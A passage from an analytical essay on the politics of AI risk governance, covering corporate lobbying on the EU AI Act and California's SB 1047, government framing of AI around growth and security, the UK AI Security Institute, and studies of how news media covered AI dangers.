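The draft AI Act reserved its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials that they worried general-purpose models would fall into this category automatically. That September the company argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", even though someone could use it for a high-risk purpose. OpenAI asked them to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks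 such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

Most of this happened. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, no longer contained the amendment, and included a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goals.

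Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose models, so it is unclear from Perrigo's documents whose lobbying made the difference. The Parliament also added duties for foundation models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not mentioned. OpenAI won on the category it cared about most, but it faced more regulation than it would have under the original proposal.

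OpenAI sent its paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. It was therefore resisting rules on present products, without mentioning extinction, well before extinction was widely discussed.

In November 2023, when negotiations on the EU's AI Act were almost finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. The French start-up Mistral had campaigned against such rules, with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. Germany's Aleph Alpha took a similar position, and both companies argued that regulation would leave Europe dependent on American technology. Mistral thus used a competition framing against rules inspired by worries about catastrophe. The campaign only partly succeeded,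 because the deal that negotiators reached in December kept binding duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

### What the lobbying figures measure

American lobbying on AI grew sharply in the same period. Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024) reported that 158 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. Other counts from the same disclosure data differ slightly, and Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* gives 648 for 2024. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* reported that companies and allied trade groups hired 85 per cent of those who lobbied on AI in 2023.

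The organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying that year, but that total covers every issue they lobbied on, and most of them were not AI developers. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 64 AI lobbyists, more than any other organisation except the US Chamber of Commerce. Microsoft had 60. Truthout reports that between 2023 and 2024 the number of health-care clients lobbying on AI rose by 64 per cent and the number in finance, insurance and property by 96 per cent. Hospitals and banks had much more reason to care about rules on how they used AI than to promote fears of extinction.

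The surge in lobbying also came after ChatGPT, so companies were reacting to an agenda that was already forming, although they may well have influenced its outcome. In the ABC News article *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists said the campaign had worked, since no bill to regulate AI was moving. They may be right, but Congress had also failed to pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, when far fewer organisations were lobbying on AI.

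### Where companies had the most weight

In *Governance fix?* (2024), Inga Ulnicane, a technology policy researcher, studied the first international efforts to govern generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, OECD reports, and Britain's AI Safety Summit. A few rich countries dominated all three. Ulnicane's summary of the work, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, argues that the debate over existential and immediate risks left out the more basic question of what the technology was for.

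She calls the result a "governance fix", by analogy with a technological fix, in which experts manage the risks quickly and the public adapts. Companies benefit because officials take the product for granted. She argues that it hardly matters which risk gets more attention, since both sides end up discussing safeguards for something that companies have already decided to build. She recommends broad public participation instead. Her analysis does not show that companies designed the narrow approach, and governments in a hurry might have arrived at it without them.

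If companies promote existential risk, it should appear most often where they have the most influence. American state governments provide a rough test. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analyzed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published, one from 2020 and the others from 2023 to 2025. They concluded that industry had disproportionate influence on the committees' work. New Jersey's committee promised to be inclusive, but of the 35 outsiders who informed its report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

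The researchers scored each report from zero to two on how fully it discussed AI's benefits and its risks in each of nine areas. For government services, benefits received 30 of a possible 36 points and risks 21. For agriculture, no committee mentioned any risk. The researchers also compared the risks mentioned in the reports against a large collection of academic work.

| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of academic sources |
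|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |

The results are almost the reverse of what the simple version of the fourth explanation predicts. Bias featured prominently, and loss of control did not appear at all. The test is imperfect because state committees focus on schools and benefits offices rather than superintelligence, and their industry guests included many start-ups as well as Microsoft and Google. Also, only one researcher matched the risks to categories, and the evidence on who took part comes mostly from a few states. Even so, the reports resemble Leach's hearings in treating AI as unavoidable and hardly considering whether to slow or refuse it.

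### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power; and Encode Justice, a youth group.

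The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level above any model known at the time. Developers would have had to:

- write and publish a safety plan, and follow it;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- protect it against theft;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

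California's SB 1047 aimed to prevent harms that included mass deaths from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said that Congress should make rules for frontier AI, and that a state law could drive engineers and businesses out of California. Meta, among others, feared that developers who released open models would be held responsible for what other people did with them. Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and asked him to drop the planned regulator and let the state punish companies only after harm occurred. He accepted much of what Anthropic asked for in August.

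| Issue | Before August | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Take "reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division, but a board within an existing agency |
| False safety statements | Perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Lawsuits before any harm | Attorney general could seek penalties | Mainly court orders to stop dangerous conduct |
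| Models adapted by others | No minimum cost | Adapter responsible only after spending $10 million |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, backed the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of which were lobbying against it. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it.

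Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based only on their size and cost, not on whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Earlier that month, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he had expressed concern about the bill's effect on California's AI industry.

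Newsom had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, on subjects such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content. This was nearly the opposite of what companies would have wanted if they were trying to make governments worry about distant dangers and leave present products alone. Yet a bill on discrimination by automated decision systems, which business groups had fought, also failed in the legislature that August. Both that bill and the one on catastrophic risk would have imposed substantial duties on companies.

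### Why companies opposed the bill

Google and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against the view that companies wanted existential-risk framing regardless of the consequences. It is weaker evidence against the theory that they wanted to keep out competitors, because the bill exempted small developers and put its costs on the largest, so it would not have protected Google or OpenAI from start-ups. They might have preferred a licensing system that covered more companies.

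A more common reply is that companies favoured the framing only while it led to voluntary measures. Altman could ask for a licensing agency in 2023 with little consequence for OpenAI, since no such law was close to passing. The promises companies made at the White House and at Seoul carried no penalties. When California came close to enacting a binding law, OpenAI opposed it and instead endorsed federal bills, including one that would make permanent the US AI Safety Institute, whose standards were voluntary.

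The companies may have meant what they said and disliked only this particular bill. Altman published his warning about superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, so he was not defending its products. He had asked Congress, not a state, to create an agency. Anthropic negotiated over the details and then came close to endorsing the bill, which a company that merely wanted to kill it would have had little reason to do.

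OpenAI's appeal to federal law looks less convincing because in the same month it supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content. It evidently did not object to state AI laws in general. It could still argue that catastrophic risks, unlike labels, are a matter of national security. But it supported the less demanding bill and opposed the more demanding one, as the cynical reading predicts. It also accepted a rule about a present harm, which the original charge against the companies does not predict.

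To tell whether a company sincerely wanted federal rules or only the appearance of regulation, a researcher would need to know what it asked for in private. Henshall contrasts the companies' cooperative public stance with their approach in closed-door meetings, but American disclosure forms do not require lobbyists to say which side of a bill they are on. Drafts of amendments would be the most useful evidence. A sincere company would send Congress text with duties and penalties comparable to those it had rejected in California, while an insincere one would keep asking every legislature to replace duties with guidelines. If Congress votes on a bill with real penalties, OpenAI's support for national safety rules in 2026 will be a better guide to its motives than Altman's testimony was.

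## The case that governments fitted risk into growth and rivalry

The fifth explanation is that governments favoured the risks that fitted their existing aims of economic growth and an advantage over other states. On this view, ministers included warnings about AI in their speeches and strategies, but acted on one only when they could present the response as good for growth or national security. They could justify addressing bias on the grounds that a distrustful public would buy less AI, and addressing catastrophic risks on the grounds that an enemy might use AI to build weapons.

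The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, states this view bluntly. In its 2024 collection of essays on national policies, *AI Nationalisms: Global Industrial Policy Approaches to AI*, the editors wrote that governments pursue competitiveness and geopolitical leverage but "cloak those objectives underneath thinly defined 'AI for social good' aims". Such motives are hard to find in a policy document, but it is easier to measure how much space officials gave each aim and what they proposed to do about it.

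### Schiff's 63 federal documents

Schiff made the most detailed measurement. He began with 66 documents that the US government listed on its AI website as key to its strategy, then removed one duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. The remaining 63 dated from January 2016 to December 2020. He coded about 2,300 pages and tagged more than 4,100 paragraphs.

He wanted to know which of two approaches to technology policy the documents followed. In the traditional approach, governments support technology for the sake of growth and national strength, and experts make the decisions. In what he called the transformative approach, technology should serve social goals, and the public should have a say. Schiff thought AI was a good place to look for the second, because so many people were calling for ethics and public participation. He divided most of his codes between the two approaches and put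 the ambiguous problems and solutions in a hybrid group. These are some of them:

| | Traditional | Hybrid | Transformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Realising AI's benefits, workforce, military and security | Privacy, safety, transparency, trust | Fairness and bias, civil rights, inequality |
| Solutions | Research and adoption, access to data | Risk assessment, standards, monitoring | Public engagement, technical fixes for ethics |
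| Focusing events | Games, technical advances, geopolitics, expert concerns | None | Protests, scandals and disasters |
| Indicators | Economy, education, geopolitics | None | Poverty, harm and fairness, scandals and disasters |

Trust and safety counted as hybrid because they sound like ethical subjects but officials often discussed them as ways to get people to use AI. Workforce items counted as traditional because most concerned the supply of skilled staff.

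Schiff found that almost as many documents mentioned ethics as innovation, but ethics was the most frequently mentioned frame in far fewer documents than innovation was.

| Frame | Documents that mention it | Documents where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

In the other seven documents, no single frame was the most prominent. All three frames appeared together in 36 documents, so officials evidently saw no difficulty in combining them.

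The events and statistics that officials cited were more one-sided. Schiff coded 274 mentions of focusing events and 294 of indicators. Nearly 96 per cent of the events and 84 per cent of the indicators were traditional, mostly meaning economic, technical or geopolitical. The traditional group also included warnings from experts, so the 96 per cent does not exactly measure interest in growth and rivalry. But Schiff found that warnings from people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking hardly appeared. Only ten documents mentioned any protest, scandal or disaster.

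The problem coded most often in the documents was the need to realise AI's benefits. Together with workforce, security and the performance of AI systems, it made up 44 per cent of all coded problems. Fairness, civil rights, inequality, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up about 16 per cent. Artificial general intelligence, the usual starting point for fears of extinction, came up as a problem fewer than 63 times in the whole collection, and Schiff left it out of his main results.

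There is strong evidence that growth came first in these years, but weaker evidence for rivalry, because few documents had geopolitics as their leading frame.

### Why ethics produced few solutions

Much of the ethical language was in introductions and mission statements, while officials' detailed plans were about other things. Four solutions made up 53 per cent of the total: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training. Fairness and bias appeared in 41 documents, but often as one item in a long list.

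Officials also tended to value ethics as a means to other goals. The Department of Commerce worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". The Department of Homeland Security wanted public trust partly to protect its own reputation.

Schiff suggests three reasons for the gap between concern and action. Two are Kingdon's tests for whether a proposal survives, technical feasibility and acceptable values. Protecting privacy looked feasible because engineers had methods for it, but for many other concerns nobody knew what to write into a rule. In 2019 the standards agency NIST reported wide agreement that AI standards should reflect ethics, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". Other demands failed the values test. American officials would consider a narrow fix for a biased algorithm, but not strict precautionary regulation or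 measures against structural inequality.

The third reason is that agencies interpreted general ethical instructions in terms of the work they already did. The road safety agency could take up the safety of self-driving cars, but it had no tools for dealing with inequality. Defence and intelligence agencies were among the most active on ethics. The military took ethics to mean questions such as whether operators could trust an autonomous weapon and how to avoid killing civilians.

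These reasons are plausible, but Schiff inferred them from the documents, and he allows that advocates may instead have lacked skill or political support. He also suggests that some of the hybrid items could be successes for ethics, because a demand for privacy may have to become an engineering standard before anyone can carry it out. Someone who counted privacy and safety as ethical problems would see a more balanced agenda in the same data.

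The study has other limits. Schiff was the only coder, and another might well have applied the "hybrid" label differently. The results rest mostly on executive documents, and Donald Trump was president for almost four of the five years, so the findings may partly describe one administration. The study period also ends nearly two years before ChatGPT's release. Officials had barely mentioned extinction by then, so the study cannot show how they treated the idea once they took it seriously.

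### The 49 documents from Europe and the United States

Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, studied a more varied collection. Their 49 documents, from 2016 to 2018, came from governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups in the EU and the United States. Six people coded the documents and met regularly to compare results. They reported themes and quotations but did not count how often each framing appeared.

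They found that the documents expected the state both to promote AI and to guarantee protection from its dangers. A British parliamentary group, for example, wanted government to "harness the opportunities and protect society from the risks". Many documents recommended public engagement as a remedy for bias and the power of a few large companies, but barely addressed how powerful interests might take over that engagement. The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, many of them from industry, and critics dismissed its ethics guidelines as "ethics washing".

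Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges*, went back to the same documents to ask what their writers thought AI was for. She had planned to study a controversy between economic growth and social goals such as health and the environment, but found none. The documents promised both and hardly discussed what to do if the two conflicted. The European Commission warned in 2018 that "European industry cannot miss the train", and in the same document credited AI with helping to fight climate change and chronic disease.

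The two collections overlap in time, and both support the view that growth was central. But ethics ranks below innovation in Schiff's figures, while Ulnicane and colleagues describe a balance between promotion and protection. This may be because the second collection includes think tanks and campaign groups, which had less reason than government departments to put growth first.

Ulnicane also found that most of the documents that discussed regulation treated it as a possible threat to competitiveness, but the Commission presented Europe's ethical and legal rules as an advantage over its rivals. This exception is a problem for the fifth explanation. If rejecting regulation and adopting it both count as pursuing growth, no evidence could count against the explanation. A fair test needs cases where officials had to give up some growth or advantage to reduce a risk.

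Studies of other countries suggest that governments put growth first even when they are not competing with a superpower. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found that 45 per cent of the national AI strategies it examined included national security as an objective, compared with 65 per cent that included international collaboration. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African strategies, found that every country in its sample described AI as a means of development. Nigeria linked AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to become a hub for the continent. The strategies' attention to safety was uneven and mostly concerned near-term risks.

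### The National Security Commission on AI

In the United States, the fullest official statement of the competition framing came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in 2018, with 15 members led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. The commission published its final report, of more than 700 pages, in March 2021, three months after Schiff's documents end. It warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

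The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making chips, and to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Chuck Schumer and three other senators asked for at least $32 billion a year in their 2024 roadmap, a figure they took from the commission. Few other claims about influence on AI policy are so clearly documented.

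The report also covered civil liberties and the reliability of military AI. The commissioners opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, but they wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. Human control was therefore part of the competition framing years before it became a slogan in 2026, though the concern at first was that a machine might start a nuclear war.

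The commission's membership makes it hard to say whose aims these were. Besides Schmidt, it included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, and senior figures from Google and Microsoft. Another member, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money. Some of what the fifth explanation attributes to governments came from the people described in the second and fourth.

Companies later used the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the responses of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and all three appealed to national security or global competition. The essay argues that once officials treat leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, they find it very hard to justify meaningful regulation. That seems right about the United States in 2025, but the effect may not be permanent, because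 a government can also decide that an uncontrolled technology is itself a security threat.

### The Paris summit

The third international AI summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, had a very different tone from Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in France. Ursula von der Leyen, who had read the extinction statement to the European Parliament 17 months earlier, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, US vice-president JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

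*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes the Paris summit as the point where governments moved from safety to "action", and their addition of innovation to the agenda in Seoul as an early sign of this change. The change fits the fifth explanation well, because it is hard to argue that officials had learned AI was less dangerous. The first full edition of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report on AI risks had come out less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

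But the summit's text also had aims other than faster growth. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covered only civil uses of AI, and according to Business Standard, the summit called for action on inequality and help for developing countries. The newspaper counted 58 countries among the signatories, along with the EU and the African Union. Ritchie and colleagues note that China signed this time.

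Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration for somewhat different reasons. Vance objected to what he considered excessive regulation. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Britain therefore wanted more attention to risk, at least on national security.

### From safety to security in Britain

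Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The title of the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included both of its aims, security and growth. The announcement introduced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

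In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement to Parliament, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he first described the prosperity that AI would bring, then said that none of it was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents". He presented risk reduction as a condition of growth, almost exactly as the fifth explanation predicts.

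Accounts differ on whether the UK AI Safety Institute's work changed along with its name. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said in the government's announcement that the institute's "focus from the start has been on security", as DIGIT reported. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, saw a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, citing the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

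Hogarth was largely right about weapons and cyberattacks, which the institute had studied since 2023. But ministers also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things it would evaluate when they set it up. In 2025 the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Research on loss of control continued, and that July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI systems with human intentions.

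When the institute changed its name, it dropped the bias framing but kept much of the existential-risk agenda. The United States did something similar in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it working on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Governments can turn fears of catastrophe into a security programme more easily than complaints about unfair hiring software.

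Hogarth's history shows that national ambition could go together with worry about AI. His 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", written five years before ministers hired him, predicted an AI arms race and asked whether Britain should have stopped Google from buying DeepMind. An AI Now Institute essay on British policy describes a government that liked to call itself third in the world in AI but was anxious about how narrow its lead was. Excluding DeepMind reduced Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent. Britain could more realistically hope to lead the world in testing AI models than in building them, which may be one reason Sunak found safety so attractive.

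### Human control returns

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The AI Security Institute, which had briefed him on the danger, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

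This was existential-risk framing, though without the term, from a head of government less than two years after Paris. It seems at first to count against the fifth explanation. Burnham mentioned good jobs and growth, but he did not present human control as a way to get them. He also asked rival states to agree on limits, which he would be unlikely to do if his main aim were to beat them.

His proposals look different when sorted by how firm they were, as Schiff sorted ethics into mission statements and solutions. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists these among them:

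| Measure | Main concern | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks | To be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| International standards from the AI Security Institute | Safety of frontier AI | For discussion |
| Cooperation from AI companies | Transparency and outside testing | Requested |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Attacks on essential services | A promised law, with fines and 24-hour reporting |
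| £500 million in the Budget | Frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | Funded |

The only law on the list deals with cyberattacks, and Burnham had a recent example in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said was probably enabled by AI tools. For human control, the list offers a principle, a request to companies and a place on a summit agenda. The division is imperfect, because some of the £500 million will pay for testing frontier models, and a prime minister cannot pass an international agreement by himself.

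The institute's later development also strengthens the case for absorption. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. In July 2026 Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, advised the new prime minister to see it partly as a source of power. They pointed out that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and that a testing industry of more than 12,500 people had grown up around it. They argued that this access helped both national security and growth. Burnham may not share their reasoning, but a government that follows it can take the risk very seriously and gain influence at the same time.

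In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement.

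Bessent's version is close to what Schmidt's commission recommended for nuclear weapons in 2021. It lets both countries keep building more powerful systems as long as a person gives the order to fire. The Chinese wording could mean only that or far more, and diplomats often choose wording because it is ambiguous in this way.

Counting words will not settle how much of the existential framing remained once it entered security policy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used two AI models to classify 883 policy texts. The models' classifications differed mainly on whether a text belonged under "safety and security" or "national security", and many texts, especially on cybersecurity, scored high on both. Officials can write very similar paragraphs about testing and incident reports whether they fear foreign hackers or losing control of AI.

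Still, the strong form of the fifth explanation, that governments use risk only as a cover for growth and rivalry, does not fit 2026 well. To win support for a cyber security bill, Burnham did not need to talk about machines that build themselves. A weaker form fits better, in which governments can believe a warning and still act first on the part that their security agencies already know how to handle. The two forms would imply different choices if a government had to delay a valuable model, or let a rival catch up, to keep control of AI. Neither Burnham's plan nor the Shenzhen talks required anyone to do either.

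## Did the press and the public lead lawmakers?

The five explanations imply different answers about who acted first. If the events of 2022 and 2023 put AI risk on the agenda, journalists and voters should have grown alarmed before ministers acted. If experts or chief executives mainly persuaded officials in private, those officials could have taken up an idea that ordinary news coverage barely mentioned. Kingdon thought the press mostly magnified movements that had started elsewhere.

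Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* gives the press a much larger role. The essay cites TIME magazine's June 2023 cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY", and describes media flooded with doomsday scenarios, followed shortly by strict AI bills. This account depends on two claims, that talk of extinction filled the news and that lawmakers responded to it. Researchers have tested the first claim fairly well but have hardly tested the second for 2023.

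### How coverage changed after ChatGPT

The press expressed worry about AI before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who studied 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as health care. Most studies from before ChatGPT found press coverage of AI positive overall.

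*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. It used 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

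The researchers used frame semantics, a method from linguistics. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles in it. For example, "warn" brings to mind a situation with a speaker and a topic. A semantic frame is therefore much narrower than a framing in the policy sense. A program labelled about 420,000 semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out the ones related to danger.

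The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 per cent before the release to 44.8 per cent after it. Part of this rise may be due to articles mentioning AI more often, 11.8 times on average compared with 8.8 before, which gave danger words more chances to appear. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, and the share of frames about warnings tripled.

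To find out what the danger was, two people each read 400 of these sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the growth came from specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28 per cent of the sentences by one reader's count and 30.5 per cent by the other's. Some of these sentences may have been about extinction, but a phrase like "AI dangers" could refer to almost anything.

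Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting articles on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Their results therefore cover the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, but almost none of the reaction to the statement. They also left out paywalled newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which officials may well read more closely than the free sites.

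They also found that after ChatGPT's release, articles contained relatively more quotations and other statements, and more references to executives and political leaders. Journalists were partly passing on what powerful people had already said. A rise in coverage can therefore be a sign that experts, companies or politicians had raised the issue first, even if most readers learned of the danger from a newspaper.

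### How much of the coverage was about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the most direct test of whether extinction dominated the news. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk, summarise each harm, and sort the summaries into categories that two of the researchers had developed by hand. One article could count toward several categories.

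| Risk | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal risks | 50.6% |
| – of which economic | 25.3% |
| – of which deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| – of which privacy | 13.6% |
| – of which discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Effects on thinking and wellbeing | 14.2% |
| Harmful content | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

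By this measure, economic harm appeared in more than three times as many articles as existential risk, and discrimination in almost twice as many, even though the existential risk category was fairly broad. It included loss of control and AI systems with goals that conflict with human interests, as well as extinction. Existential risk appeared in a little under 3 per cent of all the AI articles the researchers collected, including those that reported no harm.

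These figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. The two researchers agreed almost perfectly when they classified a sample of 1,060 harms, but GPT-4o often chose a different category from theirs. The researchers kept only the six broad categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases they had found. When they checked its answers by hand, they considered about 15 per cent plainly wrong and many of the other mismatches defensible. Errors of this size could change existential risk's share by a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to raise it from 7 per cent to first place.

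A bigger problem is that every article counts equally in these figures, so a magazine cover about the end of humanity carries no more weight than a paragraph near the bottom of a regional newspaper's website. The researchers also pooled almost three years of articles, so the average could hide a short burst of attention to extinction in May and June 2023. Freethink's essay may therefore be right about what a reader noticed that summer, even if it is wrong about what most articles on AI's dangers covered.

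For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, but only 74 were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these up and read them. They counted a piece as about risk only if risk was part of its main argument.

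Of the 74 pieces, 32 made no argument about risk, 31 were about short-term risks such as unreliable facial recognition, and 11 were about long-term risks, including threats to humanity's existence. The number of pieces grew sharply from January 2023, and those on short-term risks grew fastest. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces. Politicians wrote 14, most of which made no argument about risk and none of which were about long-term risk.

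Even among academics, the long-term warnings came from a small group. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of them, and computer scientists wrote none. A single author wrote all four of the mathematicians' pieces. The alarm seems to have come from a few determined people more than from a profession, which is roughly how the second explanation describes the early debate in Britain and America.

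Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, rather than politicians, led the Swedish debate. That is a fair description of who wrote opinion pieces, but it is weaker evidence about influence, because Swedish politicians had little reason to argue about AI law in newspapers while the EU was writing the law in Brussels. The sample is also small, and the readers divided the texts between them, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed.

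### When outlets meant different things by bias

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the team behind the 27-country comparison, shows how much the risks varied by country. It sampled 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, of which 12,385 reported harms. GPT-4o again did the sorting, this time into seven categories from a database of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it matched the researchers' own choices much more closely than in the first study.

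| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |

Malicious use ranked first in the British press by a small margin. Misuse was also one of the two dangers that the Bletchley summit took up, so the government's choice partly matched the press's emphasis. But the MIT category for malicious use covers disinformation and targeted manipulation as well as cyberattacks, and the summit mostly left misinformation to other bodies.

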